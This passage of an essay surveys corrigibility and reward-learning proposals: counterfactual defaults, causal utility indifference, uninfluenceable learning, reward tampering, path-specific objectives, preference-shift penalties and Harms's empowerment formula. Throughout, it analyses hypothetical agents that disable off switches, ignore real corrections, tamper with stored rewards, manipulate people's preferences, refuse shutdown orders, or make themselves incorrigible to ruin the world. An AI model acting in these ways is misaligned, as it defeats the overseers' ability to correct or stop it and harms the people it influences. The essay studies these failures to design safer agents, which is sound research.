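The proof works for every default, so the robot can't rig any of these, but two of them are useless. If the default never gives wristbands, which is the default closest to doing nothing, only the rare human check produces one, so the robot turns away even people it knows are adults. If the default always gives wristbands, the robot serves people it knows are minors.

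With the random default, q passes ½ exactly when p does, so the robot uses the correct threshold for serving. But serving is now worth only 0.34 · (2p − 1), about a third of its former value, so the robot has less reason to find out a guest's age. It would check IDs only if a check reduced its reward by less than about 0.12, compared with about 0.33 under the always-check default.

The stakes at the bar equal the probability that somebody would have checked the guest's ID. A random default checks it a third of the time, and in the other two thirds of cases a human checks 1 percent of guests, which gives the 34 percent. If the default chose between giving and refusing by coin toss and never checked, the stakes would fall to 1 percent.

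A random default must also give and refuse equally often, so that the errors from each cancel and the threshold stays at ½. If the default gives a wristband half the time, refuses a quarter of the time and checks a quarter of the time, the robot serves anyone with more than about a 2 percent chance of being an adult. If it instead refuses half the time and gives a quarter of the time, the robot serves only guests with more than about a 98 percent chance.

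To choose a good default, the designer must therefore already know a procedure that would reveal the fact that should decide the reward. The procedure has to work, but it can be impractical, since nobody has to follow it. Suppose the default for an agent with an off switch is to sit quietly in a locked room. An agent that followed this default would learn whether people press the switch on an idle machine, which is not what people want to know when they supervise a working one.

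### Learning the answer without changing it

An unriggable process can still give an agent a reason to change its reward. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent whose side is decided by a coin toss. It gets a reward of 1 if its side wins, but before the toss it can reverse this, so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. White and black are equally likely, so the probability that the agent will be rewarded if white wins is ½ whatever it does, which makes the process unriggable. The agent still reverses its reward, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

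They therefore define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix the probability of each reward and the agent's actions can only uncover those facts. The policy counterfactual has this property. If the default is to leave the reward alone, the coin determines which side the agent should want to win, and pressing the "reverse" button doesn't change that.

They tested the idea in a grid where a robot can collect money, for a reward of 10 if its correct goal is banking, or a stethoscope, for a reward of 1 if its correct goal is medicine. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The robot can ask about its goal from its father, who is one square away, or its mother, who is two squares away. A standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and splits its reward evenly between the two goals if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent uses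 the default "go straight to the mother", so its goal is whatever she would have told it.

When both agents knew that the mother would answer banker and the father doctor, the counterfactual agent went straight to the money and earned 9.9. The standard agent walked to the mother first, although it already knew her answer, and earned 9.5. When both parents would have answered doctor, the standard agent avoided them and took the money. It valued this at 4.9, but by the correct goal it earned −0.1, compared with 0.9 for the counterfactual agent.

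In a third version, each parent was equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. The standard agent asked the father because he was closer, and expected a reward of 5.2 but really earned 2.45. The counterfactual agent walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0. When the parents were certain to agree, both agents asked the father and earned the same reward.

These earnings are "real" only if the mother is right. The researchers used the default both to build the counterfactual agent and to grade it, so the test shows that the agent follows its default but not that the mother was the right person to ask.

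### Losing control in the real world

The method's main drawback, which Armstrong and O'Rourke state themselves, is that it isn't useful if people want X to give them control over the agent in the actual world. Suppose a manager cuts the wristband off an adult who has drunk too much. The robot keeps serving this guest because they would have had a wristband under the always-check default. As explained in the first section, an agent can ignore a real press of the off switch in the same way.

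Armstrong and colleagues also point out that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence those people. Making the process unriggable requires settling a great deal in advance, including the definitions of terms such as "asking" and "parent".

### The causal counterfactual

Armstrong and O'Rourke's alternative, the causal counterfactual, lets the actual event decide. It replaces the press and its absence with two stand-in events, Y_press and Y_none, that the agent can't rig. The score is

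I_press · R₀ + I_none · R₁

At any moment, the probability of Y_press can be no higher than the probability of a real press if the agent tried its hardest to prevent one. Likewise, the probability of Y_none can be no higher than the probability of no press if the agent tried its hardest to cause one. Once a press has definitely happened, Y_none therefore has probability zero, and the agent maximizes only R₀. If the press definitely hasn't happened, the agent maximizes only R₁. Before either is certain, the agent can't gain by changing the odds of a press, because doing so doesn't change the stand-ins' probabilities. The definition also requires that each stand-in be statistically independent of its reward and that at least one of them always remain possible.

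For the concert robot, the stand-ins are "a human checked this guest, who is an adult" and "a human checked this guest, who is a minor". At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving a checked adult, loses 1 for serving a checked minor, and gains nothing for serving anyone else. Wristbands are always correct among checked guests, so a guest with a wristband is worth serving. Giving out extra wristbands at the door doesn't change who gets checked or how old they are, so the robot has no reason to do it.

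The robot now responds to the real wristband, but it gives the bar reward very little weight. After it gives a wristband to someone who looks like an adult, and no correction follows, serving them is worth only 2/299, or about 0.007. If the effort of handing over a drink outweighed that, the robot would serve nobody. The designer can multiply the bar reward by 100 to compensate, but this works only if the designer knows how rare the checks are.

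Armstrong and O'Rourke get similar behaviour by giving the robot a constant reward whenever no human checks and the ordinary reward whenever one does. An agent gains nothing by planning for cases where its reward is constant, so the robot acts as though a human were going to check every guest.

The limit on the stand-in events also restricts which switches the method can protect. In the switch example, disabling the switch reduces the probability of a press to zero. Y_press must then have probability zero from the start, and after a real press neither stand-in would remain possible. So before using the method, the designer must add some chance of a press that the agent can't remove. For the robot, the human checks provide that chance.

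The essay *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a hypothetical mechanism of this kind for a button. A hidden device rarely forces the button down and, equally rarely, holds it up. The agent can see the button but not the device, and it values only the worlds in which the device acts. In those worlds nobody can change the button's position, so the agent has no motive to press the button or guard it.

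But the agent then plans as if people's intentions had nothing to do with the button. If the two rare cases have equal weight, it would accept a bet at slightly better than even odds that the button will stay up, even while someone is reaching for it. In some of the worlds it values, people press the button, it doesn't move, and they attack the AI by other means, such as bombs. The agent therefore also has a reason to prevent these attacks, for example by psychologically manipulating people. The essay concedes that telling people never to resort to force if the button fails would be brittle and unrealistic.

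A later essay, *the best value indifference method so far*, attributes both problems to treating a hidden device and a person's decision as interchangeable. It proposes correcting the agent's estimates instead. If an action is expected to shift the probability of a reward, the agent adds an equal and opposite correction afterwards. In the switch example, disabling the switch would lower the probability of a press from ½ to 0, so the correction adds ½ back and the agent's reward remains an even mixture of the two rewards. With R₀ at zero, disabling the switch is worth 4 and leaving it alone is worth 5. Leaving it alone causes no expected shift, so a real press has its full effect.

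This agent makes sensible bets and needs no separate device. But after it has tampered with something, it may pursue a different reward from the one people now want, and according to the essay, such differences can accumulate.

### Chance at the start, or chance later

The formula for I_Y is based on what the default policy would have led to from the same starting situation. It averages over all later chance events, even those whose outcomes the agent has already seen. The value of I_Y therefore depends on which facts the model includes in the starting situation.

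In the switch example from the first section, leaving the switch alone was worth 5 and disabling it was worth 4. That calculation assumed that people had already decided whether to press it when the agent started. Suppose we instead model the press as a later coin toss. The starting situation then contains no information about the press, so I_Y is ½ whatever happens, and a finished task is always worth 5. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it finishes half the time and averages 2.5. If it disables the switch, it always finishes and gets 5 − 1 = 4, so it disables the switch. Y is unriggable in both models, but the agent leaves the switch alone only in the first.

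The wristband robot has the same problem. Suppose the default is to give everyone a wristband, and a human has just caught a minor wearing one. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's main model, the human check happens by chance after the robot acts, so q is still 0.99 and the robot serves the minor. One of their proofs uses an equivalent model in which the starting situation already includes whether a human will check. In that model q is 0, because the human would have caught this guest under the default too.

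Armstrong (2018) proves in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* that this rewriting is possible for any fixed number of turns. A designer can move all the randomness in a model into its starting state, so that this state and the agent's actions determine everything afterwards. This would fix the switch example, but the general method can produce enormous models. For an environment with five states and one choice between two actions, it gives 488,281,250 states, although a model built by hand needs only eight.

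Including more in the starting situation doesn't always improve the result. Suppose the default is to sort guests by appearance. If the model draws a guest's appearance afresh for the counterfactual, an adult would have a wristband with probability 0.67 and a minor with probability 0.33, the same as under the random default. The robot then serves guests who are probably adults. If the starting situation includes appearance, any guest who looks like an adult has a q of at least 0.99. The robot would serve such a guest even after checking their ID and finding that they were 15, because the default would have made that mistake. The always-check default avoids this problem because its result depends only on the guest's age, which every version of the model includes in the starting situation.

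### One hidden coin or two

Even when all the chance is at the start, the designer may not be able to tell from observations which model is right. Armstrong gives an example in which an agent chooses once between two actions, each of which leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. In one environment, a separate hidden coin decides the result of each action. In another, a single coin decides both. Whichever action the agent takes, it sees the same even odds in both environments. But with a single coin, the agent can use the result it sees to work out for certain what the other action would have done, while with two coins the other result is still a toss-up.

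Armstrong calls such environments equivalent but not counterfactually equivalent. To tell them apart, several agents would have to take different actions while sharing the same hidden coins. A real agent gets only one attempt at each moment, so repeating the experiment doesn't help.

For an off switch, suppose the agent can work slowly or fast, and people press half the time in either case. The default is to work slowly. The agent works fast, nobody presses, and it finishes. Whether anyone would have pressed if it had worked slowly depends on the operators:

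- If half of them stop everything and half stop nothing, nobody would have pressed. I_Y is 0 and the agent gets the full task reward.
- If each operator tosses a fresh coin for each way of working, I_Y is ½ and the agent gets half.
- If half of them stop only slow work and half stop only fast work, somebody would have pressed. I_Y is 1 and the agent gets nothing.

The difference affects what the agent does. Suppose slow work is still worth 10 but fast work is worth 16. Working slowly has an expected value of 5 in all three cases. Working fast has an expected value of 8 in the first case, 4 in the second and 0 in the third. The agent should work fast only if the first description of the operators is right, and it can't tell whether it is from any record of past presses.

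*Uninfluenceable learning agents* applies Armstrong's pair of environments to an agent that can either wait for a person to choose its reward or choose one at random itself. Choosing at random is a quick way to learn what the person would have chosen if the same hidden fact determines both choices, but it tells the agent nothing about the person's choice if the two are independent.

Better learning doesn't remove this uncertainty. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent that performs well on a broad enough set of prediction tasks must have learned roughly what each action does. But even exact knowledge of each action's effects leaves counterfactuals open. Nayebi's proof compares two models that each use a fair coin. In one, the next state copies the coin whichever of two actions the agent takes. In the other, one of the actions reverses it. Each action gives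 even odds in both models, but the models imply opposite results for the action not taken. Nayebi concludes that the designer must settle the question by specifying how chance links the results of different actions.

If the link is unknown, it may still be possible to calculate a range. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) derives bounds that hold for every causal model consistent with the transition probabilities, even when those probabilities are known only as ranges. Without further assumptions, such bounds tend to be loose or to run from 0 to 1, and they get worse over many steps. For the slow and fast work, the range is exactly 0 to 1.

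Lally and colleagues narrow their bounds with two assumptions. Under one of them, counterfactual stability, a different action could have changed the outcome only if it would have made another outcome more likely relative to the one observed. People press half the time either way, so this assumption implies that nobody would have pressed during slow work, as in the first group of operators. The assumption may be sensible for many machines, but it is wrong for people who object to only one way of working.

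The designer also can't safely use one end of the range. Before the agent starts, the probability of a press under slow work is ½. If the designer always takes the lower end, working fast reduces this probability to 0 and the agent keeps the full reward whenever it finishes, so the event is riggable again. If the designer always takes the upper end, working fast raises the probability to 1 and the agent gets no reward for finishing. It then has a strong reason to stick to the default, even where people would have been happy for it to do something better.

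## What people would have said or wanted under a default policy

Many agents learn their goals from people's ratings, corrections and answers to questions. A designer can base such an agent's goal on what people would have said or wanted if the agent had followed a default policy, not just on whether somebody would have pressed a switch.

Without a safeguard like this, an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it can gain by influencing the people who teach it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent earns reward for objects it pushes into a goal area, and two numbers stored in the grid set the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The user wants diamonds, so the numbers should be +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock, but they start out swapped. The user corrects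 them if the agent comes to the user's square, but the agent can also walk around the user, and it can reverse either number by stepping on it.

Suppose the goal area has room for one diamond and two rocks. An agent that accepts the correction can earn at most 1 per step, by delivering only the diamond. If it avoids the user and delivers the two rocks, it earns 2. If it also reverses the number for diamonds, it can deliver all three objects and earn 3, so it does that.

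### Facts the agent can discover but not change

The previous section mentioned uninfluenceable learning, in which facts about the environment fix the right reward and the agent can only uncover them. Armstrong and colleagues define this exactly. Let μ be a possible environment, including the people in it, and let h be everything the agent has done and seen. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the probability it gives to each reward function R has the form

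P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The designer fixes the first factor in advance, and the second is the agent's evidence about which environment it is in.

Suppose an agent has to maximize a reward function written in an envelope. If someone wrote the function an hour ago, the agent can only read it. If the agent has to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. A third option is for the agent to maximize what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. It can still write a note, but the note gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

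The policy counterfactual from the previous section applies this idea to any learning process. The designer works out which histories the default policy π₀ would lead to in each environment, and lets the original process turn those histories into rewards:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

Unriggability is a weaker condition. If each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently of the other, a child who asks one of them for career advice can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. But suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. If asking either parent only revealed which career was already right, both banking and medicine would have to be the right career. They can't both be, so the child's choice of parent determines which one is right.

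Uninfluenceability prevents an agent from changing the facts that determine its goal, but the designer still has to pick sensible facts. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same behaviour, as long as the set of possible environments is large enough. For the child, the counterpart uses odd mixtures of rewards. When both parents would say banker, its reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The chess agent that arranges to be rewarded for losing also has an uninfluenceable counterpart that behaves the same way.

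### Feedback under a safe default

Everitt and colleagues use the feedback that people would have given under a safe policy, one that nobody has optimized for reward and that influences people as little as possible. The agent maximizes the reward function it would have now if it had followed that policy.

In the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. If the agent has already learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that under the safe policy diamonds would be worth +1 and rocks −1. Delivering only the diamond is then worth 1, delivering everything is worth 1 − 2 = −1, and delivering only the rocks is worth −2. Avoiding the user or reversing the stored numbers changes none of these values, so the agent delivers only the diamond.

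Under the safe policy, the agent never leaves the user's square, so the user gives no feedback about the rest of the grid. Suppose the agent finds a crate in a far corner, and its initial reward function gives +2 for delivering crates. The user would never have mentioned crates under the safe policy, so the counterfactual reward for a crate is still +2. If the user now sees the agent pushing the crate and shouts at it to stop, the agent delivers the crate anyway. The shout doesn't count because the user would have had no reason to shout under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may ignore real corrections in this way. A default policy that explored more would produce more feedback, but it would also have more influence on the people giving that feedback.

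An alternative, called direct learning, would let the agent learn from the shout. Direct learning treats what the user wants as a hidden fact and all feedback as evidence about it. But the designer must specify how likely each piece of feedback is, given each thing the user might want. The agent can't learn this from experience, because it never observes the true reward. An agent whose model assumes a roughly rational user will also misinterpret feedback from a user it has deceived. The counterfactual method only requires the agent to predict feedback, which it can learn to do if people respond the same way in the real world as they would under the default.

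Under three assumptions, the counterfactual agent's only motive for influencing its real reward function is to learn more about the counterfactual one. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other people can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. The motive to learn can also be dangerous, since the agent could forcibly interrogate a user to learn more about what they want.

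Everitt and colleagues suggest a precaution in case a default turns out badly. The agent can plan as if its current learning process will stay in place, which leaves it no reason to stop people from replacing that process. If users find that the agent is ignoring them, they can switch it to a learning process that follows their latest corrections.

### Removing the motive

People's beliefs and preferences can also affect an agent's reward when the agent doesn't learn its goals from them. A recommender system that is rewarded for every click does better if its users' tastes become more predictable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such parts of the world delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what state they should be in and that deliberate manipulation can easily harm them.

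Their solution is to score each action as if it had no effect on the delicate part. Write Z for the delicate part, a for the action under consideration and ā for a default action. The designer predicts how Z would develop after ā, and then calculates the agent's total reward U for taking action a while Z follows that predicted course:

score(a) = E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]

The method is called a path-specific objective because it rewards the agent only for what it achieves along causal paths that don't pass through Z. To predict Z, the designer can simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how Z normally changes, or assume Z stays as it is.

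In one example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The reward is 1 for taking the long route and 10 for taking the short one, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can clear it by barging them into a river. An ordinary agent does this. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long route, because it scores barging as if the person were still in the way afterwards.

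Suppose the agent sometimes moves at random and accidentally knocks the person into the river. It then takes the shorter route, because the prediction now starts with the person in the water. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. But like the stepwise inaction baseline, it gives the agent no reason to undo the harm by pulling the person out.

To apply the method to the switch example, we treat whether the agent is on or off as delicate and make leaving the switch alone the default. Leaving it alone is then worth 5 and disabling it is worth ½ × 10 − 1 = 4, just as with the policy counterfactual. Farquhar and colleagues treat the counterfactual method of Armstrong and colleagues as a special case of their own method. But if disabling the switch saves effort worth 1, it is worth ½ × 10 + 1 = 6 and the agent does it, because the objective removes the benefit of tampering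 without adding a penalty for it.

For this reason, they also require the delicate part to be stable, which means that an agent with no motive to change it is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but survives fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But they know of no way to prove stability, and they note that the content a user finds most interesting might also radicalize that user.

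The paper's own experiment used an unstable system, with simulated recommenders that chose among ten types of article for ten types of user. Users returned more often if they liked what they were offered, and became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Simulating a random default policy worked slightly better than the two simpler ways of predicting Z. But preferences kept drifting, because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics again and again, whether or not it has an incentive to change their preferences. Even recommending articles at random caused some drift.

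As with the policy counterfactual, experiments alone can't determine what Z_ā would have been beyond a single time step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

### Penalizing shifts in preferences

If preferences aren't stable, the designer can make the change itself count against the agent. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers uₜ and the item the user chooses as another list xₜ. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, written xₜ · uₜ, gives the user's engagement. They then ask how engaging the same items would have been for a user with "safe" preferences:

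D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(safe) ]

D is large when a recommender's choices suit the user it has shaped but wouldn't have suited the user under the default.

"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" uses two kinds of safe preferences. These are the user's initial preferences and "natural preferences", which the user would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. The paper's ideal baseline is a person who could see and consider all the available content, but no such person exists to provide data. The training score adds up engagement under the actual, initial and natural preferences, with equal weights.

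The test used simulated users because nobody can observe real preferences directly. The users began with similar preferences, but other preferences would have made their choices more predictable, which gave recommenders an incentive to change the users' preferences. One type of recommender considered only the next choice, and another planned for long-term engagement. The table gives total scores for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

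| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its choices would have been worthless to users if they had kept their initial preferences. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30 percent. The penalized recommender had a much higher sum, but this is weak evidence that the penalty protects people, because the recommender was trained to maximize that sum.

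A company would have to estimate all this before releasing a recommender, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer preferences from 7,500 records of past choices. When they used this model to train the long-term recommenders and scored them by the users' true preferences, the sums were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders than for training them. Its estimate for the unpenalized long-term recommender in the table was 2.05 under natural preferences, when the true figure was −1.09, though this was still below its estimate for the penalized one.

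The random recommender isn't neutral either, because in this simulation users who saw random items drifted in the opposite direction from users of the trained recommenders. Calling that drift natural makes it a standard that other recommenders have to match.

An agent can also have reason to change people's preferences when its score depends only on the preferences they would have had without it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and does nothing about it. An AI assistant that acts on these default preferences will motivate him to become a poet. He then finds that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him, because he would still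 want it if he had never tried it.

### Harms's measure of manipulation

In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, and sketched a formula for it:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim( P(V | π), P(V | π₀) )

The first term measures how much the AI adds to people's power. An AI that maximized this term alone might brainwash people if that made them more powerful, so the second term compares their values V under the AI's policy π with their values under the null policy π₀, in which the AI takes no action. The similarity is 1 if the two probability distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge. One function that Harms suggests is e⁻ᴰ, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

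D = Σ p · ln( p / p₀ )

Suppose a person is equally likely to end up with either of two outlooks if the AI does nothing. If the AI teaches them the history of philosophy, the probabilities become 80 and 20 percent. Then D is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19, and the similarity is 0.82. The AI therefore teaches them only if doing so increases the first term by more than about 21 percent. The calculation would be the same if the AI had used a drug to produce the same change in probabilities. Harms acknowledges that the measure discourages even harmless teaching.

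It also discourages the AI from protecting people. Suppose a propagandist will shift the person's probabilities to 80 and 20 percent unless the AI steps in. The null policy lets this happen, so the shifted values become the reference. If the AI does nothing, the similarity is 1, but if it blocks the propaganda and the probabilities stay even, the similarity is only 0.80. When a reader raised this objection, Harms agreed and added that the problem is worse, because if people used a tool from the AI to protect themselves, the AI might have to manipulate them on the propagandist's behalf.

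A third problem appears over longer periods. If an AI did nothing, people would probably switch it off and build another one that worked. Suppose this replacement would gradually have changed their values in the same way as the propagandist. The actual AI then scores 0.80 if it leaves people's values alone and 1 if it changes them as the hypothetical replacement would have.

These objections are based on the formula itself because there are no experiments to draw on. Harms said in an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal. Harms has since withdrawn the formula because of an error in the power measure, but the difficulties with the similarity term don't depend on that error.

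### A counterfactual that lasts one minute

Harms's proposed repair limits the counterfactual to the present moment. Harms supposes that in each minute the AI has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of freezing until the minute is over. The reference is then what the person would value if the AI had just frozen.

This solves the replacement problem, since nobody replaces an AI because it paused for a minute. It also allows some kinds of protection. If the person asks for a fortress that keeps propagandists out, the AI can build it, because the building work doesn't change anyone's values from one minute to the next, and the finished fortress protects the person whether or not the AI is paused. But if the AI protects the person by filtering messages as they arrive, pausing it would let the propaganda through. Blocking the propaganda then makes the person's values differ from the reference, so the AI again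 has a reason not to block it.

Slow manipulation is a bigger problem. Suppose the AI raises the probability of one outlook from 50 to 80 percent over five hours, by a tenth of a percentage point each minute. Each new comparison starts from what the AI has already achieved. Even the product of all 300 similarity scores is about 0.9993, compared with 0.82 for making the same change in a single step. Updating the baseline this way allows the AI to teach philosophy, but it also allows the AI to brainwash people gradually.

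The AI could also schedule a persuasive message for the next day. The message changes nothing in the minute the AI schedules it, and in the minute it arrives, it would have arrived even if the AI had frozen, so it never affects the score. The stepwise inaction baseline also missed delayed effects like this, and researchers tried to fix that by forecasting further ahead.

That doesn't work well here. If the forecast assumes that the AI resumes after a minute, the AI would schedule the message for then, and the person's values would end up the same. If it assumes that the AI stays frozen, people would replace it, and the original problem returns. Harms suggests widening the window a little, but a window of several hours, long enough to cover the slow manipulation described above, would also give people time to react to the AI's absence.

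### Which influences are legitimate

No window separates teaching from manipulation, because both can change a person's values by the same amount and at the same speed. A reader of Harms's proposal suggested that each instruction should instead allow a normal amount of influence. For example, a request to learn about philosophy would permit about as much change as philosophy lessons usually cause. Harms found the idea promising but worried that an AI might use all the permitted influence to fulfill a deal with a propagandist who pays AIs to brainwash their users. The reader agreed that the influence would also have to be of a kind that people would expect from the task. This requires somebody to decide which kinds of influence people would expect.

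The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives a more general reason why a formula can't make this decision. In one example, Bob rates conspiracy content at −100. If an AI shows it to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates further content at +100. An AI that goes by his ratings at the time will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, while one that goes by his default preferences will leave him alone. Leaving him alone seems right for conspiracy theories, but similar numbers could describe someone who dreads exercise until a trainer gets them started, and in that case the influence seems welcome. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own retelling of the example, and conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to identify the right objective from the mathematical structure alone.

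All eight objectives compared either encouraged some undesirable influence or were too cautious. One of the cautious ones allows the AI to influence people only if they would consider the result at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies, and the reluctant exerciser would get no help either.

Choosing inaction as the default still requires a judgement about which influences on a person's values are legitimate. The designer accepts whatever advertisers, friends and propagandists would have done to those values, and treats only the AI's contribution as suspect. Choosing a safe policy for collecting feedback requires a similar judgement about which conversations leave people free to say what they want. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision. The designer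 has to make these decisions before the agent can work out what anyone would have wanted, so a mistake in them becomes part of the reference.

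## Random values as the zero point of human power

In Harms's formula, the AI's reason to do anything useful comes from the empowerment term, not the similarity term. Harms says people have power when their values shape the world through their actions. The formula therefore uses a person's own values to judge how much better the world is when they act on those values than when they act on values drawn at random.

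### The formula

A set of values v gives every outcome a number. The designer chooses a probability distribution Q over possible sets of values, and w is another random draw from Q. Write a(v) for the action that a person with values v would take, and o(a, w) for the outcome when a person takes action a while really holding values w. Then

power(v) = E[ v(o(a(v), w)) ] − E[ v(o(a(w), w)) ]

The part before the minus sign is the own-values term, and the part after it is the random-values term. In both, the outcome is scored by v and the person holds w, so only the action differs. In the own-values term, the person mistakenly takes the action that would suit v. This term is high only if the world responds to that action even though the person holds w.

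Averaging over every v in Q gives the person's power in a particular situation. Empowerment is the gain over the null policy π₀:

empowerment(π) = E[ power | π ] − E[ power | π₀ ]

Harms first compared the person's action with the null action, which is doing nothing. But suppose an AI can read what the person wants from their body language, and rearranges the world to suit them as soon as they do anything. Doing something is then much better than doing nothing, so the person would appear to have a lot of power, even though it makes no difference which action they take. Random values avoid this mistake because someone acting on random values also does something.

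### Alice's dinner

Harms's example is a queen called Alice, whose servants bring her dinner. On a scale from −100 to 100, pizza is worth 80 to her, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite 90 percent of the time and each of the other foods 5 percent of the time. Her servants are unreliable. They bring what she ordered 70 percent of the time, and each of the other foods 15 percent of the time. Her chance of getting pizza is

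0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645

and her chance of getting each of the others is 0.1775. The own-values term is therefore

0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5

If Alice's order followed random values, all three foods would be equally likely to arrive, so the random-values term is (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or 13.3. Her power is about 31.

With servants who always bring what she orders, the own-values term rises to 70 and her power to about 57, which Harms rounds down to 56. If the servants instead read her mind and always bring her favourite food, whatever she orders, Alice eats pizza every night but her power is 0. In both terms of the formula, these servants bring the favourite food of someone with values w, so each term averages 13.3. Her power would also be 0 if an AI forced her to order pizza, because her order would no longer depend on her values.

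An AI that is sure it knows what people want may see no reason to stop when they tell it to. Harms's measure gives such an AI no credit for guessing correctly, which is desirable in a measure of corrigibility.

### Fixing the odds in advance

Q is not an estimate of what people really value, because the AI could then increase their power by changing their values. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and ten equally likely sets of values, each of which assigns 1 to a different outcome and 0 to the other nine. An obedient AI brings about whatever the person asks for. The own-values term is then 1, and the random-values term is 0.1 because a random request has a one in ten chance of being the right one. Power is the difference between the two terms, 0.9.

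With only two equally likely sets of values, the same obedient AI would give people a power of 0.5. If Q followed people's real values, the AI could raise their power from 0.5 to 0.9 by making their values more varied, without serving them any better. If their power were negative, the AI could raise it to zero by making everyone want the same thing.

Harms removes this incentive by fixing Q in advance and giving simpler values a higher probability. Harms calls this choice somewhat arbitrary, but a uniform distribution usually isn't possible because there are infinitely many possible sets of values. The designer has to choose the probabilities, as with random default policies.

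A fixed Q also makes the AI ignore evidence about what people are likely to want. This helps in the original shutdown problem. Even if the AI is almost certain that the person will tell it to shut down, it waits for the order, because shutting down early would leave it unable to obey any other order.

But over longer periods, ignoring this evidence gives the AI a reason to refuse to shut down. Suppose a person gives one order a day for ten days, the AI adds up their power over all ten, and shutting down is one of the ten possible favourites. On the first day, the person orders a shutdown. If the AI obeys, the person has a power of 0.9 that day and 0 on each of the other nine, because no AI is left to respond. If the AI ignores shutdown orders but obeys all others, the person's power is 0.81 every day, or 8.1 in total. The AI therefore refuses, however strong the evidence that the person will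 still want it off tomorrow.

Harms suggested having the AI put most of the weight on the present. On the first day alone, obeying gives the person more power (0.9 versus 0.81), so the AI shuts down.

### A reward for ruin

In late 2025 Harms published a follow-up essay describing a much worse problem. Because the formula subtracts the random-values term, the AI can increase its score by making that term as low as possible. Harms had assumed the AI couldn't lower it without also lowering the own-values term, but the AI can tell the two apart. In the random-values term, the person's action always matches their values, because both come from w. In the own-values term, the action comes from v and the values from w, so they match only by coincidence. An AI that can read people's values could therefore obey whenever the action and the values disagree, and make the world as bad as possible whenever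 they agree.

Add an eleventh outcome to the example, ruin, which is worth −1 by all ten sets of values. For an AI that follows this strategy:

- In the own-values term, the action and the values differ nine times out of ten, and the AI brings about the favourite outcome of v, worth 1. They match one time in ten, and the AI ruins the world. The average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
- In the random-values term, they always match, so the average is −1.

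Power is 0.8 − (−1) = 1.8, twice the obedient AI's 0.9. Real people usually act on their own values, so this AI would ruin the world almost every time. Harms suggests it could easily do this by making itself incorrigible and then turning as much of the universe as possible into garbage.

The rest of the corrigibility formula doesn't prevent this. The AI can keep the similarity term high by leaving people's values alone until it ruins the world. If power under the null policy is zero, ruin still scores higher than obedience whenever similarity is above one half. Subtracting power under the null policy doesn't help either, because that number is the same whatever the AI does.

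None of the other researchers who read the original essay seem to have noticed the flaw. Harms found it while working through a small problem at a reader's request, and now advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything that represents a person's values. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein's argument against a version of utility indifference had led to almost the same advice.

### Two attempted repairs

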